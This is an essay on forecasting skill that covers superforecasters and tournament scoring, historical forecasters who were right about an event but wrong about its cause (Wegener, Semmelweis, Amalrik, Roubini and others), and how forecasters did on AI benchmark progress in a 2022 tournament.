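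The economist John Cochrane offered a different defence. He argued that hedgehogs understand causes, so they should be good at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to inflation if the central bank cuts interest rates. Tetlock had mostly asked for unconditional forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock replied that conditional claims are very hard to test, because a forecaster can always say that the government did not adopt quite the right policy. They doubted the defence but had no direct evidence against it. Tetlock's scores are therefore much better evidence about the hedgehogs' predictions than about their explanations.

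Hedgehogs can also be useful to people who don't believe them. Tschoegl, who once wrote forecasts of the Japanese economy for a bank in Tokyo, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one. The two hedgehogs widen the range without moving the average much because they err in opposite directions, whereas including only the pessimist would pull the average down.

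### Superforecasters and the stability of skill

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a public forecasting contest whose only aim was accuracy. Over four years, five research teams estimated the probabilities of hundreds of events, such as a deadly clash in the South China Sea or the fall of a government. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

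The project called its best forecasters "superforecasters". It chose them by a single measure, their rank at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Each year the top 2% joined elite teams for the following season.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had depended only on luck, about 2% would have kept it. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

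Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) go further in *Forecasting Tournaments* and say that superforecasters showed no regression toward the mean, the usual tendency of top performers to do less well the next time. That is hard to reconcile with 30% of them losing their status. A likely explanation is that some individuals did slip back, but working in elite teams raised the group's scores enough to hide it.

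The best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. An hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Of the lessons that trained forecasters noted using, only comparing the case with similar past cases was associated with greater accuracy. Forecasters who start from base rates in this way will seldom make outlier forecasts. Tetlock has said that commitment to self-improvement predicts success about three times as well as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo could find no data behind the figure.

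Forecasters who stay close to the consensus also tend to be good. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies in which the people whose forecasts were nearest to the group's combined forecast were among the top performers. This counts against habitual contrarians, but less against someone who usually agrees with the others and disagrees sharply once, like the careful forecaster at the toy company, whose rare prediction of a bestseller deserved attention.

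Someone choosing a forecaster can look at past scores or psychological tests. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared the two in a later IARPA tournament. Before the first season in 2018, volunteers spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers then followed 326 of them through 188 questions. After every ten answers became known, they checked what best predicted accuracy on the later questions.

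Before any answers were known, the tests helped somewhat to predict who would be accurate. After only 20 questions, the forecasters' tournament records predicted this better. At first, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they revised them. Accuracy became the best single predictor after about 40 questions. In a separate check on 64 new questions, the tests alone had a correlation of 0.22 with later accuracy. Past accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 after adjustment for the difficulty and timing of the questions, and adding the tests did not improve it.

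Skill looked less stable here than in the Good Judgment Project. Accuracy in the first half of the season correlated with accuracy in the second half at 0.36 to 0.40. The volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, so luck affected their scores more. In a second season, paid participants answered about 55 questions each, and the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6.

Someone who predicts one crash every ten years would need 400 years to make 40 crash forecasts, but they could answer 40 ordinary questions about the economy in a few months. Tetlock found that experts who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on long-range ones, and on questions outside their field. A good score on the 40 questions would be some reason to take the crash forecast seriously, although nobody knows how far the skill carries over to crashes.

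### Bias, noise and information

The statistician Ville Satopää worked with Mellers, Tetlock and others on a model of why some forecasters score better. It treats an event as the result of many small influences, called signals. A forecaster detects some of the signals and also reacts to things that have no bearing on the event. Forecasts can go wrong in three ways. Bias is a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Lack of information leaves a forecaster unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

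Suppose that half the questions in a long tournament each have a 20% chance of resolving "yes" and the other half each have an 80% chance. The table gives the Brier scores various forecasters should expect.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Cannot tell the questions apart and always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Can tell them apart and says 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| Can tell them apart but always says 10 points too much (bias) | 0.17 |
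| Can tell them apart but goes 20 points too high or too low at random (noise) | 0.20 |
| The average of four noisy forecasters with independent errors | 0.17 |

Averaging forecasts reduces noise because random errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. If four people each guess 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high.

Satopää and his co-authors used the model to study how training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters into elite teams improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. They expected training mainly to reduce bias, and elite teams also to find more information, but more than half of the improvement from all three methods came from less noise. Consistency is therefore much of what makes a forecaster good, and many outlier forecasts are probably just noise.

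An outlier can't reduce noise, but can add information. Suppose a bank examiner has read files that nobody else has seen, and can split the 20% questions evenly into those with a 5% chance and those with a 35% chance. The examiner's expected score on those questions improves from 0.16 to about 0.14, and the rest of the group could improve theirs by listening. An outlier may also offset a bias that everyone else shares. If most economists leave private debt out of their models and so underestimate the risk of a crisis, adding Keen's forecast would move the average in the right direction. So would adding the forecast of someone who predicts a crisis every year. That person can look wise when the crowd is too optimistic, even though correcting the crowd's bias takes no knowledge of the particular case.

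There is some evidence that dissenters in tournaments have useful information. Mellers and colleagues describe an algorithm that made its combined forecast bolder when the spread of individual forecasts suggested a contrarian minority. It improved accuracy on data from the Good Judgment Project without using the dissenters' identities or track records. However, these were minorities among many volunteers, and several people who independently disagree with the crowd are better evidence than one.

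### What the questions left out

IARPA wanted questions that would quickly separate good forecasters from bad ones. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose events that a reasonable person would give a 10% to 90% chance. This range excludes most discontinuities, which informed people usually consider much less likely than 10% until shortly before they happen. Tetlock's earlier study ran for longer, but the success of the rule that predicted more of the same suggests that the experts seldom faced a large change. Anyone good at spotting shocks therefore had little chance to show it, as in the calm years that Denrell and Fang studied.

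Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, has pressed this objection hardest. He and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" in a 2022 paper. They are concerned with fat-tailed quantities, for which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Deaths in war are an example, because one world war can kill more people than hundreds of border clashes. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting border clashes and still miss the world war that causes most of the deaths.

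The Brier score barely penalizes some large relative errors about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic war is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, which is 100 times too low. The error adds about 0.0001 to the expected penalty, the same as saying 51% when the true chance is 50%. A logarithmic score, which is also proper, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes the error about the war about 180 times as much as the error about the even chance. But a war with a 1% chance each year may not come for a century, so even a logarithmic score would take very long to reveal the mistake in practice.

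Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments never aimed to measure extreme risks. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because patients still can't see predators miles away. They also argue that better forecasts and greater caution can go together. A forecaster's accuracy determines how many false alarms come with a given level of protection, and the user chooses the level. Their rough estimates, based on tournament results, are as follows.

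| Share of real threats caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: superforecasters | Harmless cases that set off an alarm: ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These figures strengthen the case against the hedgehogs. A minister who wants to catch 84% of threats would do better to ask accurate forecasters to warn sooner than to consult less accurate people who warn more by temperament. But the table also shows that the advantage shrinks quickly when threats are rare. If one case in a hundred is a real threat, superforecasters who catch 84% of the threats will raise about 59 false alarms for each threat they catch. Even that estimate assumes they forecast rare events as well as ordinary ones. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly.

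Their strongest argument is that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and without some judgment of how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. They ask what an American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had good track records. The question is fair, but track records on ordinary questions would have helped him only if forecasting skill extends to pandemics.

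Both sides are guessing on that point. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that no one had tested whether their ways of choosing and training forecasters produce people who can forecast extreme risks well. They proposed scoring forecasters on nearer events that might give early warning of a catastrophe. Tetlock has since helped run studies that ask superforecasters and specialists about such risks. In the first study, the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

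## Outliers who were right about the event and wrong about the cause

Tournament organizers mostly avoid questions about discontinuities, so the evidence on people who foresaw one has to come from history. The four cases below are from geology, medicine, Soviet politics and finance. In each, someone correctly expected what most informed people did not, but named a cause that later researchers wholly or partly rejected. Popular accounts have simplified all four stories, usually by making the forecaster seem more right, or the opponents more foolish, than they were.

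### Wegener and continental drift

On 6 January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that South America and Africa had once formed a single block and had since moved apart. Wegener (1922) recalled in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (*The Origin of Continents and Oceans*) that he had noticed the matching coastlines in 1910 but dismissed the idea as improbable. He changed his mind in the autumn of 1911, when he came across a survey of fossils that pointed to an old land connection between Brazil and Africa. His claim was mainly about the past, but it came with a forecast. If the continents had drifted for millions of years, they were probably still drifting, and surveyors should be able to measure the movement.

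Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that they could not have sunk, because continents consist of lighter rock that floats on the denser rock beneath. *The Origin of Oceans* (Ocean Science History, 2016) adds that the rise and fall of land bridges should have made the sea flood the land and then retreat, but the rocks held no record of such floods. Wegener also had evidence from ancient ice. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, some of which now lie in the tropics. With those continents joined around the tip of Africa, the ice covers a single region near the South Pole.

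Wegener offered tentative explanations of what moved the continents, although a popular story says he had none or was sure of the wrong one. In 1912 he guessed that currents inside the Earth might be responsible, but added that it was too early to analyse the causes. By 1922 he preferred two other forces: the "pole-flight" force, a slight push towards the equator that the Earth's rotation gives to a floating continent, and a westward drag from the pull of the sun and moon. He still wrote that nobody could yet settle the question of the forces.

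The calculations Wegener cited put the pole-flight force at no more than a two-millionth of a continent's weight, about the pull on an object of the same weight on a slope that drops half a millimetre in a kilometre. He thought that even this small a force could move a continent over millions of years if the rock below behaved like a very thick liquid. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys answered that the forces were far too weak. He argued that rock strong enough to hold up mountains would not yield to such forces, and that a tidal drag strong enough to shift continents would soon have stopped the Earth from turning. Jeffreys was right about the forces, and most geologists took his argument as a reason to reject the drift as well.

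Wegener's worst error was about how fast continents move. Danish surveyors had compared old and new measurements of Greenland's longitude and concluded that it had moved away from Europe by 9 metres a year between 1823 and 1870 and by 32 metres a year between 1870 and 1907. They had determined longitude by observing the moon, a method with typical errors of 100 to 250 metres. A critic said the real errors might be large enough to explain the whole movement, but Wegener thought this went too far. Greenland and Europe are separating by about 2 centimetres a year, so the later figure was more than a thousand times too high.

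Wegener believed the measurement partly because it agreed with his own estimate. He thought the North Atlantic had opened only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which would mean southern Greenland had moved away from Scotland at 18 to 36 metres a year. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, traces this belief to a tally of twenty specialists' opinions on when each land bridge had disappeared, so Wegener took his dates from people whose theory he rejected. For the South Atlantic, the specialists largely agreed on a much older date, and his estimate of 20 centimetres a year was less than ten times too high.

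The false speed then made the false cause look stronger. The physicist Paul Epstein assumed a drift of 33 metres a year, worked out how stiff the underlying rock would have to be, and concluded that the pole-flight force could and must move continents that fast. This reasoning was circular. The speed also apparently came from Greenland, which was supposed to be moving west, while the pole-flight force acts towards the equator. Another physicist, Wilhelm Schweydar, assumed stiffer rock and got about 20 centimetres a year. By modern estimates, the rock is at least a hundred times stiffer than Schweydar assumed, which would reduce the drift to 2 millimetres a year at most.

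Geologists now think that heat from inside the Earth keeps the solid rock of the mantle slowly circulating, and that the plates of the Earth's surface are the top of this circulation. When they adopted the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s, they kept Wegener's single ancient continent, his idea that continents move sideways, and his explanation of the Himalayas as the result of a collision between India and Asia. They dropped the forces and speeds he proposed and his idea that continents push through the ocean floor. The plates include the ocean floor, and Ocean Science History notes that the movement of continents is now seen as only a side effect.

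Geologists had a plausible mechanism before the 1960s. In 1927 the British geologist Arthur Holmes wrote to Charles Schuchert, an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, that currents in the mantle could move the continents, and offered him a paper. Schuchert turned it down. Krill, whose book openly takes Wegener's side, treats this as part of a concerted effort to hold the theory back, but the letters show that at least two leading American opponents knew of a possible cause. Geologists in the southern hemisphere and continental Europe were much more sympathetic to the theory than those in Britain and North America.

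Wegener's later predictions had mixed results. In 1928 he pointed American geologists to evidence that could refute him. Several deposits in the United States, including one near Boston, looked as if ice had laid them down when his maps put the area near the equator. He predicted that they would turn out to be something else, and none proved to be from an ice sheet of that period. This prediction depended on where the continents had been, not on the forces he wrongly thought had moved them. He died on an expedition in Greenland in 1930, still wrongly believing that the island was moving many metres a year.

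### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students worked in the first clinic and midwives in the second. Many more mothers died of childbed fever in the first. In March 1847, Jakob Kolletschka, a professor at the hospital, died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. Ignaz Semmelweis, a young doctor in the first clinic, saw that the findings from Kolletschka's own autopsy closely resembled those from the dead mothers. He concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined. In May, he made everyone wash their hands in chlorinated lime before touching a patient.

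| Mothers who died | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1848, the first full year of washing | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Few medical claims of the time had evidence as good as the evidence that washing prevented deaths. In April 1847, the last full month before the washing began, 18% of mothers in the first clinic died. In June about 2% did. April was an unusually bad month, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But it stayed low throughout the next year and matched the rate in the second clinic, where the patients had the same food, weather and crowding. Older records also supported the claim. Before 1823, when the hospital's doctors did few autopsies, about 1% of mothers died, and in the ten years after autopsies became routine about 5% did.

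Semmelweis never claimed that anything living caused childbed fever, although people often say he discovered germs. At first he blamed matter from corpses. In October 1847, doctors examined a patient with a discharging cancer and then twelve other women, eleven of whom died. He then widened the cause to any decaying animal matter, including matter from living patients. In his 1861 book, he stated that this caused every case of childbed fever. For the few cases with no visible outside source, he said the decaying matter had formed inside the mother's own body.

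Semmelweis's sweeping theory annoyed doctors who thought the disease had many causes, including bad air, in line with the miasma theory of the day. Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post in Vienna, listed thirty causes. Doctors were certainly also more opposed because Semmelweis hurt their pride by telling them they had killed their patients. But he also waited fourteen years to publish a full account, and many foreign doctors knew his work only from brief and sometimes garbled reports. Some in Britain thought he was repeating what they already believed. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen had argued in 1795 that doctors and midwives spread the disease, and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston had made the same argument in 1843.

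In 1879 Louis Pasteur identified chains of bacteria, now called streptococci, in women with childbed fever. Under germ theory, Semmelweis was still right that the mothers and Kolletschka had died of the same kind of infection, that attendants carried it on their hands, and that disinfection prevented it. But the danger came from bacteria, not decay. Bacteria multiply, so a tiny amount can kill, and a nurse with a sore throat who has never been near a corpse can infect a ward. A hospital that followed Semmelweis's theory exactly would have watched for rotting matter and overlooked her. His choice of disinfectant was also partly lucky. He picked chlorinated lime because it removed the smell of corpses from the hands, but it worked because it killed the bacteria.

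Semmelweis's mistake about the cause did little harm to his later predictions. He left Vienna in 1850 and took charge of a maternity ward in Pest, where only 8 of 933 mothers died of childbed fever in about five years. When deaths rose at another clinic in the city, he blamed dirty bed linen, which made sense under both his theory and germ theory. But he misjudged how to persuade people. He wrote open letters calling his opponents murderers, and most of them were still unconvinced when he died in an asylum in 1865.

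### Amalrik, Carrère d'Encausse and the end of the Soviet Union

In the spring of 1969 Andrei Amalrik, a Russian historian and dissident, predicted in his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* that it would not. Most Western specialists then regarded the Soviet Union as a permanent rival, and few paid him much attention. Amalrik had first chosen 1980 because it was a round number, and a friend persuaded him to change it to 1984 in honour of George Orwell's novel. Some admirers are therefore wrong to treat the date as a near miss that shows how precise his analysis was.

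Amalrik argued that the Soviet leaders had come to care only about keeping power, so the system could not reform itself or choose able successors. It could drift on for years, but a severe shock would destroy it. He expected that shock to be a long war with China, beginning in the second half of the 1970s. Such a war seemed more plausible then than it does now, because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969. He expected the army to wear itself out in the east while Germany reunited and the Soviet Union lost its hold on Eastern Europe. The non-Russian republics would then break away, first the Baltic states, the Caucasus and Ukraine, then Central Asia.

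Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, a French historian, published *L'Empire éclaté* (*The Shattered Empire*) in 1978. She used Soviet censuses showing that the main Muslim peoples of Central Asia had grown by about half between 1959 and 1970, while the number of Russians had grown by 13%. These peoples had kept their languages and customs, seldom moved away and rarely married Russians. She concluded that the national question was the most serious problem facing the Soviet state, that the state seemed unable to solve it, and that the greatest challenge would come from Central Asia. Her reputation for predicting the collapse comes in good part from the book's title. The book gave no date and did not describe how the state would end.

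The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. There had been no war with China, and the two countries had restored normal relations in 1989. The Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova led the move to secede, much as Amalrik had expected. The Central Asian republics did the opposite of what readers of Carrère d'Encausse expected. In a referendum in March 1991, more than 90% of voters in each chose to keep the Union. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence, eight days after the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Central Asia had some serious unrest, including riots in Kazakhstan in 1986, but it did not bring down the state.

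Most historians' explanations of the Soviet collapse include a stagnant economy, Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to relax censorship and allow contested elections, his reluctance to use large-scale force, the national movements in the western republics, and the failed coup of August 1991, though historians still disagree about how much each mattered. Russia itself also turned against the Union under Boris Yeltsin, which neither Amalrik nor Carrère d'Encausse foresaw. Gorbachev's rise is especially hard to reconcile with Amalrik's account, because he was an able reformer and the account held that the system could not produce one. One could answer that his reforms destroyed the system, which is close to what Amalrik expected to happen to a regime too rigid to change safely.

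Amalrik died in a car accident in Spain in 1980, so he has almost no later record to judge. The dissident Natan Sharansky recalled that in 1984, when he was in prison, KGB officers laughed at Amalrik's prediction and said that Amalrik was dead and they were still there. Carrère d'Encausse became one of France's best-known authorities on Russia, and the Académie française elected her in 1990, a year before the Soviet collapse.

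Carrère d'Encausse's mistake about where the trouble would start mattered to anyone who acted on it. Alexandre Bennigsen, a scholar of Soviet Islam in Paris, held a similar view, which found supporters in Washington. In the mid-1980s the CIA helped smuggle Uzbek-language Korans into Soviet Central Asia, partly in the hope of causing unrest there. A government that expected the Soviet collapse for Amalrik's reasons would have watched the Chinese border, and one that expected it for Carrère d'Encausse's reasons would have watched Tashkent. Neither would have had much reason to watch Vilnius, where a nationalist movement won the 1990 elections and declared independence.

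### Roubini, Schiff, Whitney and the crisis of 2008

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, had two accounts of the coming crisis. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) collects dated statements from people who warned of it, and most of Roubini's are about housing. In the summer of 2005 he said that American house prices, after inflation, would probably fall by at least 30% over three years. In August 2006 he wrote that the housing slump was enough by itself to cause a recession. That November he described how the slump would spread from builders to car makers and other manufacturers, and then to shops. House prices did fall by that much, though it took about six years, and the recession began in December 2007.

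His other account was about the dollar. In an early 2005 paper, Roubini and the economist Brad Setser warned that foreign central banks, above all in Asia, might soon stop lending the United States the money to cover its trade deficit. The dollar would then drop sharply, American interest rates would jump and the economy would have a "hard landing", perhaps within two years. In the autumn of 2008, frightened investors around the world instead bought American government bonds, so the dollar rose and the interest rates on those bonds fell.

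Many economists had made the same mistake. *Macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis* (Institute for New Economic Thinking) describes how they concentrated on the "China problem", meaning the imbalance between Chinese lending and American borrowing. The newer view focuses on banks' balance sheets. Large American and European banks had taken out short-term dollar loans to buy mortgage securities. When the securities lost value, the banks' lenders wanted their money back, and the scramble for dollars pushed the currency up.

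Roubini was therefore right about the housing slump and wrong about the dollar. The legend of "Dr Doom" includes only the housing prediction. His later record on timing is poor, including his prediction of a slump in 2013 or 2014. He also dismissed the rise in share prices that began in March 2009 as a temporary rally, but it lasted for most of the next eleven years.

Peter Schiff, an American stockbroker, told television audiences in 2006 that the United States economy was like the Titanic. His book *Crash Proof*, published early in 2007, predicted the end of the housing bubble and the failure of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Schiff belongs to the Austrian school of economics, which treats saving and production as the only sound basis for growth. He thought Americans had saved too little, borrowed too much from foreigners and relied on a central bank that created money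 too freely. He therefore expected the dollar to collapse, and advised his clients to buy foreign shares and gold. In the 2008 crisis, foreign shares fell further than American ones and the dollar rose, so many of his clients lost heavily.

Schiff applied the same theory again when the Federal Reserve created large amounts of money to fight the recession, warning of runaway inflation and possibly hyperinflation. Inflation then stayed below 4% for more than ten years. It reached an annual rate of 9% in 2022, which was painful but far below hyperinflation, usually defined by economists as prices rising by 50% a month. His advice to buy gold did much better than his inflation forecast. The price of gold more than doubled between the end of 2008 and the late summer of 2011.

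Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, became famous for a narrower prediction. On 31 October 2007 she wrote that Citigroup, then one of the largest banks in the world, was so short of capital that it would have to cut its dividend. The bank's shares fell sharply, its chief executive resigned within days, and it cut the dividend in January. She was right about the event, the cause and roughly the timing.

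In December 2010 Whitney said on television that there might be 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that people should worry about this within the next twelve months. Investors rushed to sell their municipal bonds. The defaults of 2011 came to a few billion dollars, and investors who kept their bonds earned about 10% that year. Whitney went wrong because she had moved to a subject that only looked similar to banking, not because she had a wrong theory of the banks. A bank can run out of cash in a week if its lenders lose confidence, whereas most cities have borrowed for decades at fixed rates and can raise taxes or cut services before they stop paying.

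### Bezemer's review of those who had warned

Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, wanted to exclude people who were right only by chance, so he set four conditions for inclusion in his list. Each person had to explain the reasoning behind the forecast, connect a fall in property prices to a recession, have made the prediction in public, and give some indication of timing. He left out Raghuram Rajan, whose well-known 2005 paper on the dangers of modern finance did not say when trouble might come. Twelve people remained, including Roubini, Schiff, the Yale economist Robert Shiller and Steve Keen.

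According to Bezemer, the twelve shared an "accounting" view of the economy, which tracks who owes what to whom. In this view, a bubble starts when banks lend more than businesses and shoppers need for ordinary production and spending, and the extra money goes into houses and shares. Their prices rise, so owners can borrow more against them, which pushes prices up again. Meanwhile, a growing share of income goes on interest and repayments. Once borrowers can take on no more debt, spending falls, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

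He contrasted this with official forecasters' models. One of the leading American models had about 600 variables and 410 equations but left out household debt and the flow of credit. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that ran it put the chance of a recession below 50%. *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, published by the Levy Economics Institute, compares this with the institute's own April 2007 forecast that growth would slow almost to zero by 2008. The Levy forecast was also too high, since it expected growth to recover towards 3% in 2009 and 2010, but output fell by more than 2% in 2009.

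The comparison of models is the strongest part of the review. No data could have made the official model produce a debt crisis, because it had no debt in it. The claim that the twelve were right because of a shared theory is much weaker. Bezemer argued that lucky guessers would have had little theory in common. But he only listed people who had explained how falling property prices would lead to a recession, which is hard to do without mentioning debt. By his own account, only three of the twelve had explicit accounting models. Schiff and the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer followed the Austrian school of economics, and the British writer Fred Harrison relied on a property cycle he thought lasted 18 years.

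Bezemer also looked only for people who had been right and did not count false alarms, though his appendix contains some apparent examples. Richebächer had been predicting since 2001 that housing would cause a deep recession. The Danish economist Jakob Brøchner Madsen said in 2003 that the worst recession since the Second World War was coming, but Denmark's economy then grew for several years.

Keen's forecast for Australia looked better in June 2009 than it does now. He had written in 2006 that Australia would go into recession long before it reduced its debts. Bezemer supported this with official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink in 2009. It grew instead, and Australia avoided the recession that most rich countries suffered. Keen also expected Australian house prices to fall by about 40%. They rose, and in 2010 he walked from Canberra to Australia's highest mountain because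 he had lost a bet on them. His theory of debt did not account for what a government could do to delay a recession, or for how much Australia would gain from China's demand for its iron ore.

### Two outliers who were simply wrong

In 1967, two years before Amalrik wrote his essay, William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat who had served in several poor countries, published *Famine 1975!* Many experts worried about food supplies, but the Paddocks went further than most. They predicted that population growth would bring famine to much of the poor world by 1975, and said it was too late to prevent it. They advised the United States to send food aid only to the hungry countries it could save, which in their view excluded India and Egypt.

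The Paddocks, like Carrère d'Encausse, started from real population figures that many politicians preferred to ignore. But new varieties of wheat and more fertilizer helped India more than double its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. Bangladesh and Ethiopia had terrible famines in the 1970s, but the general famine did not come. If the American government had followed the brothers' advice, it might have caused some of the deaths they predicted.

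Ravi Batra, an economics professor in Dallas, predicted that a depression worse than that of the 1930s would begin in 1990 and, according to *Books by Ravi Batra and Complete Book Reviews* (Publishers Weekly), last until 1996. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that a vanity press had first published his book, *The Great Depression of 1990*. Simon & Schuster then published it, and when share prices crashed in October 1987 he became one of the most sought-after interview subjects in the country. The crash made him famous as a prophet more than two years before his depression was due to begin, although it was not the event he had predicted and no depression followed it.

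Armstrong (1988) examined Batra's methods in *Review of Ravi Batra, The Great Depression of 1990*. Batra had found that the growth of the American money supply peaked every third decade from the 1770s to the 1970s, with one exception, but this made only six cycles. Armstrong pointed out that a real cycle should still appear if one started each decade in a different year or used figures from other countries, and Batra had tried neither. The rest of Batra's argument came from the Indian spiritual leader P. R. Sarkar, who taught that warriors, intellectuals and acquirers of wealth take turns ruling society. Batra blamed depressions on the concentration of wealth. He proposed taxing the rich and advised them to keep their money in cash.

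Armstrong predicted that Batra would become "rich and wrong". A recession did begin in July 1990. *['Dr. Doom' Stands by His Predictions of Gloom]* reported that Batra was still predicting the end of capitalism seven months later.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) conceded that a few of Batra's predictions had been "close to the mark". The recession ended the month after the article appeared. Share prices roughly quadrupled over the decade, so readers who followed his advice and kept their savings in cash missed those gains. A Publishers Weekly review of his next warning, *The Crash of the Millennium*, described his analyses as "so often wrong".

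In 1993 Batra won an Ig Nobel Prize, a joke award, for his books predicting a depression. *Economic crises, the Turing Test, and the Igs* (Improbable Research, 2009) includes a letter from a reader who wanted the prize withdrawn, arguing that the financial crisis had proved Batra right except for the dates.

Any list of vindicated outliers is a selected sample, because people compile it after the event by looking for those who expected it. Such a search can miss people like Michel Garder, a French officer and writer who predicted in 1965 that the Soviet regime would collapse by 1970. Few people now remember him, and few would remember Amalrik if the Soviet Union had lasted until 2020. The four cases can therefore show how a person may be right about an event and wrong about its cause, but not how often such outliers turn out to be right.

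### What the forecasters had noticed

Most of the successful forecasters had noticed something real that others ignored or explained away. Wegener had the matching rocks and the traces of ice, Semmelweis had the death rates of two clinics, Carrère d'Encausse had the censuses, and Roubini had house prices far above their usual level. Amalrik had less data and relied on his own experience of Soviet officials, but he was right that they ran a much weaker state than it appeared from abroad.

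A real pattern was not enough, however, as the Paddocks' population figures show. The evidence also varied greatly in quality. Semmelweis could compare two clinics in the same building and then change one of them. Wegener had evidence from fossils, ice and mountains that would be unlikely to match unless the continents had moved. Batra had only six peaks on one graph. An outsider could have seen these differences before learning who was right.

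Mistakes about causes did the most damage when a later prediction depended on them. Semmelweis could keep saving mothers without knowing what he was washing off his hands. Wegener could predict where traces of ancient ice would be found without knowing what moved the continents, but his beliefs about when they had separated made him badly wrong about their speed. Amalrik based his date for the collapse on a war with China, and Carrère d'Encausse picked the wrong republics because she focused on birth rates. The damage was greatest for Schiff, because his theory of money determined both what he told his clients to buy before the crash and what he expected after it.

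## The forecasters who expected fast AI progress

Most of the outliers described so far became known because people looked, after an event, for those who had predicted it. For AI, researchers have asked large groups for numerical forecasts in advance and then scored all the answers. Until recently, anyone who expected AI to improve as fast as it has was usually an outlier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

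From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This tournament was the first study of extreme risks that Tetlock helped run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

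By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of the 38 were about what AI systems could do. Three of these used standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results.

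| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected these results. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, both close to the worst possible. Likelihood ratios separate the groups more clearly, since the experts gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence, because the rapid improvement of language models led to all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of 2 to 4.

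On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

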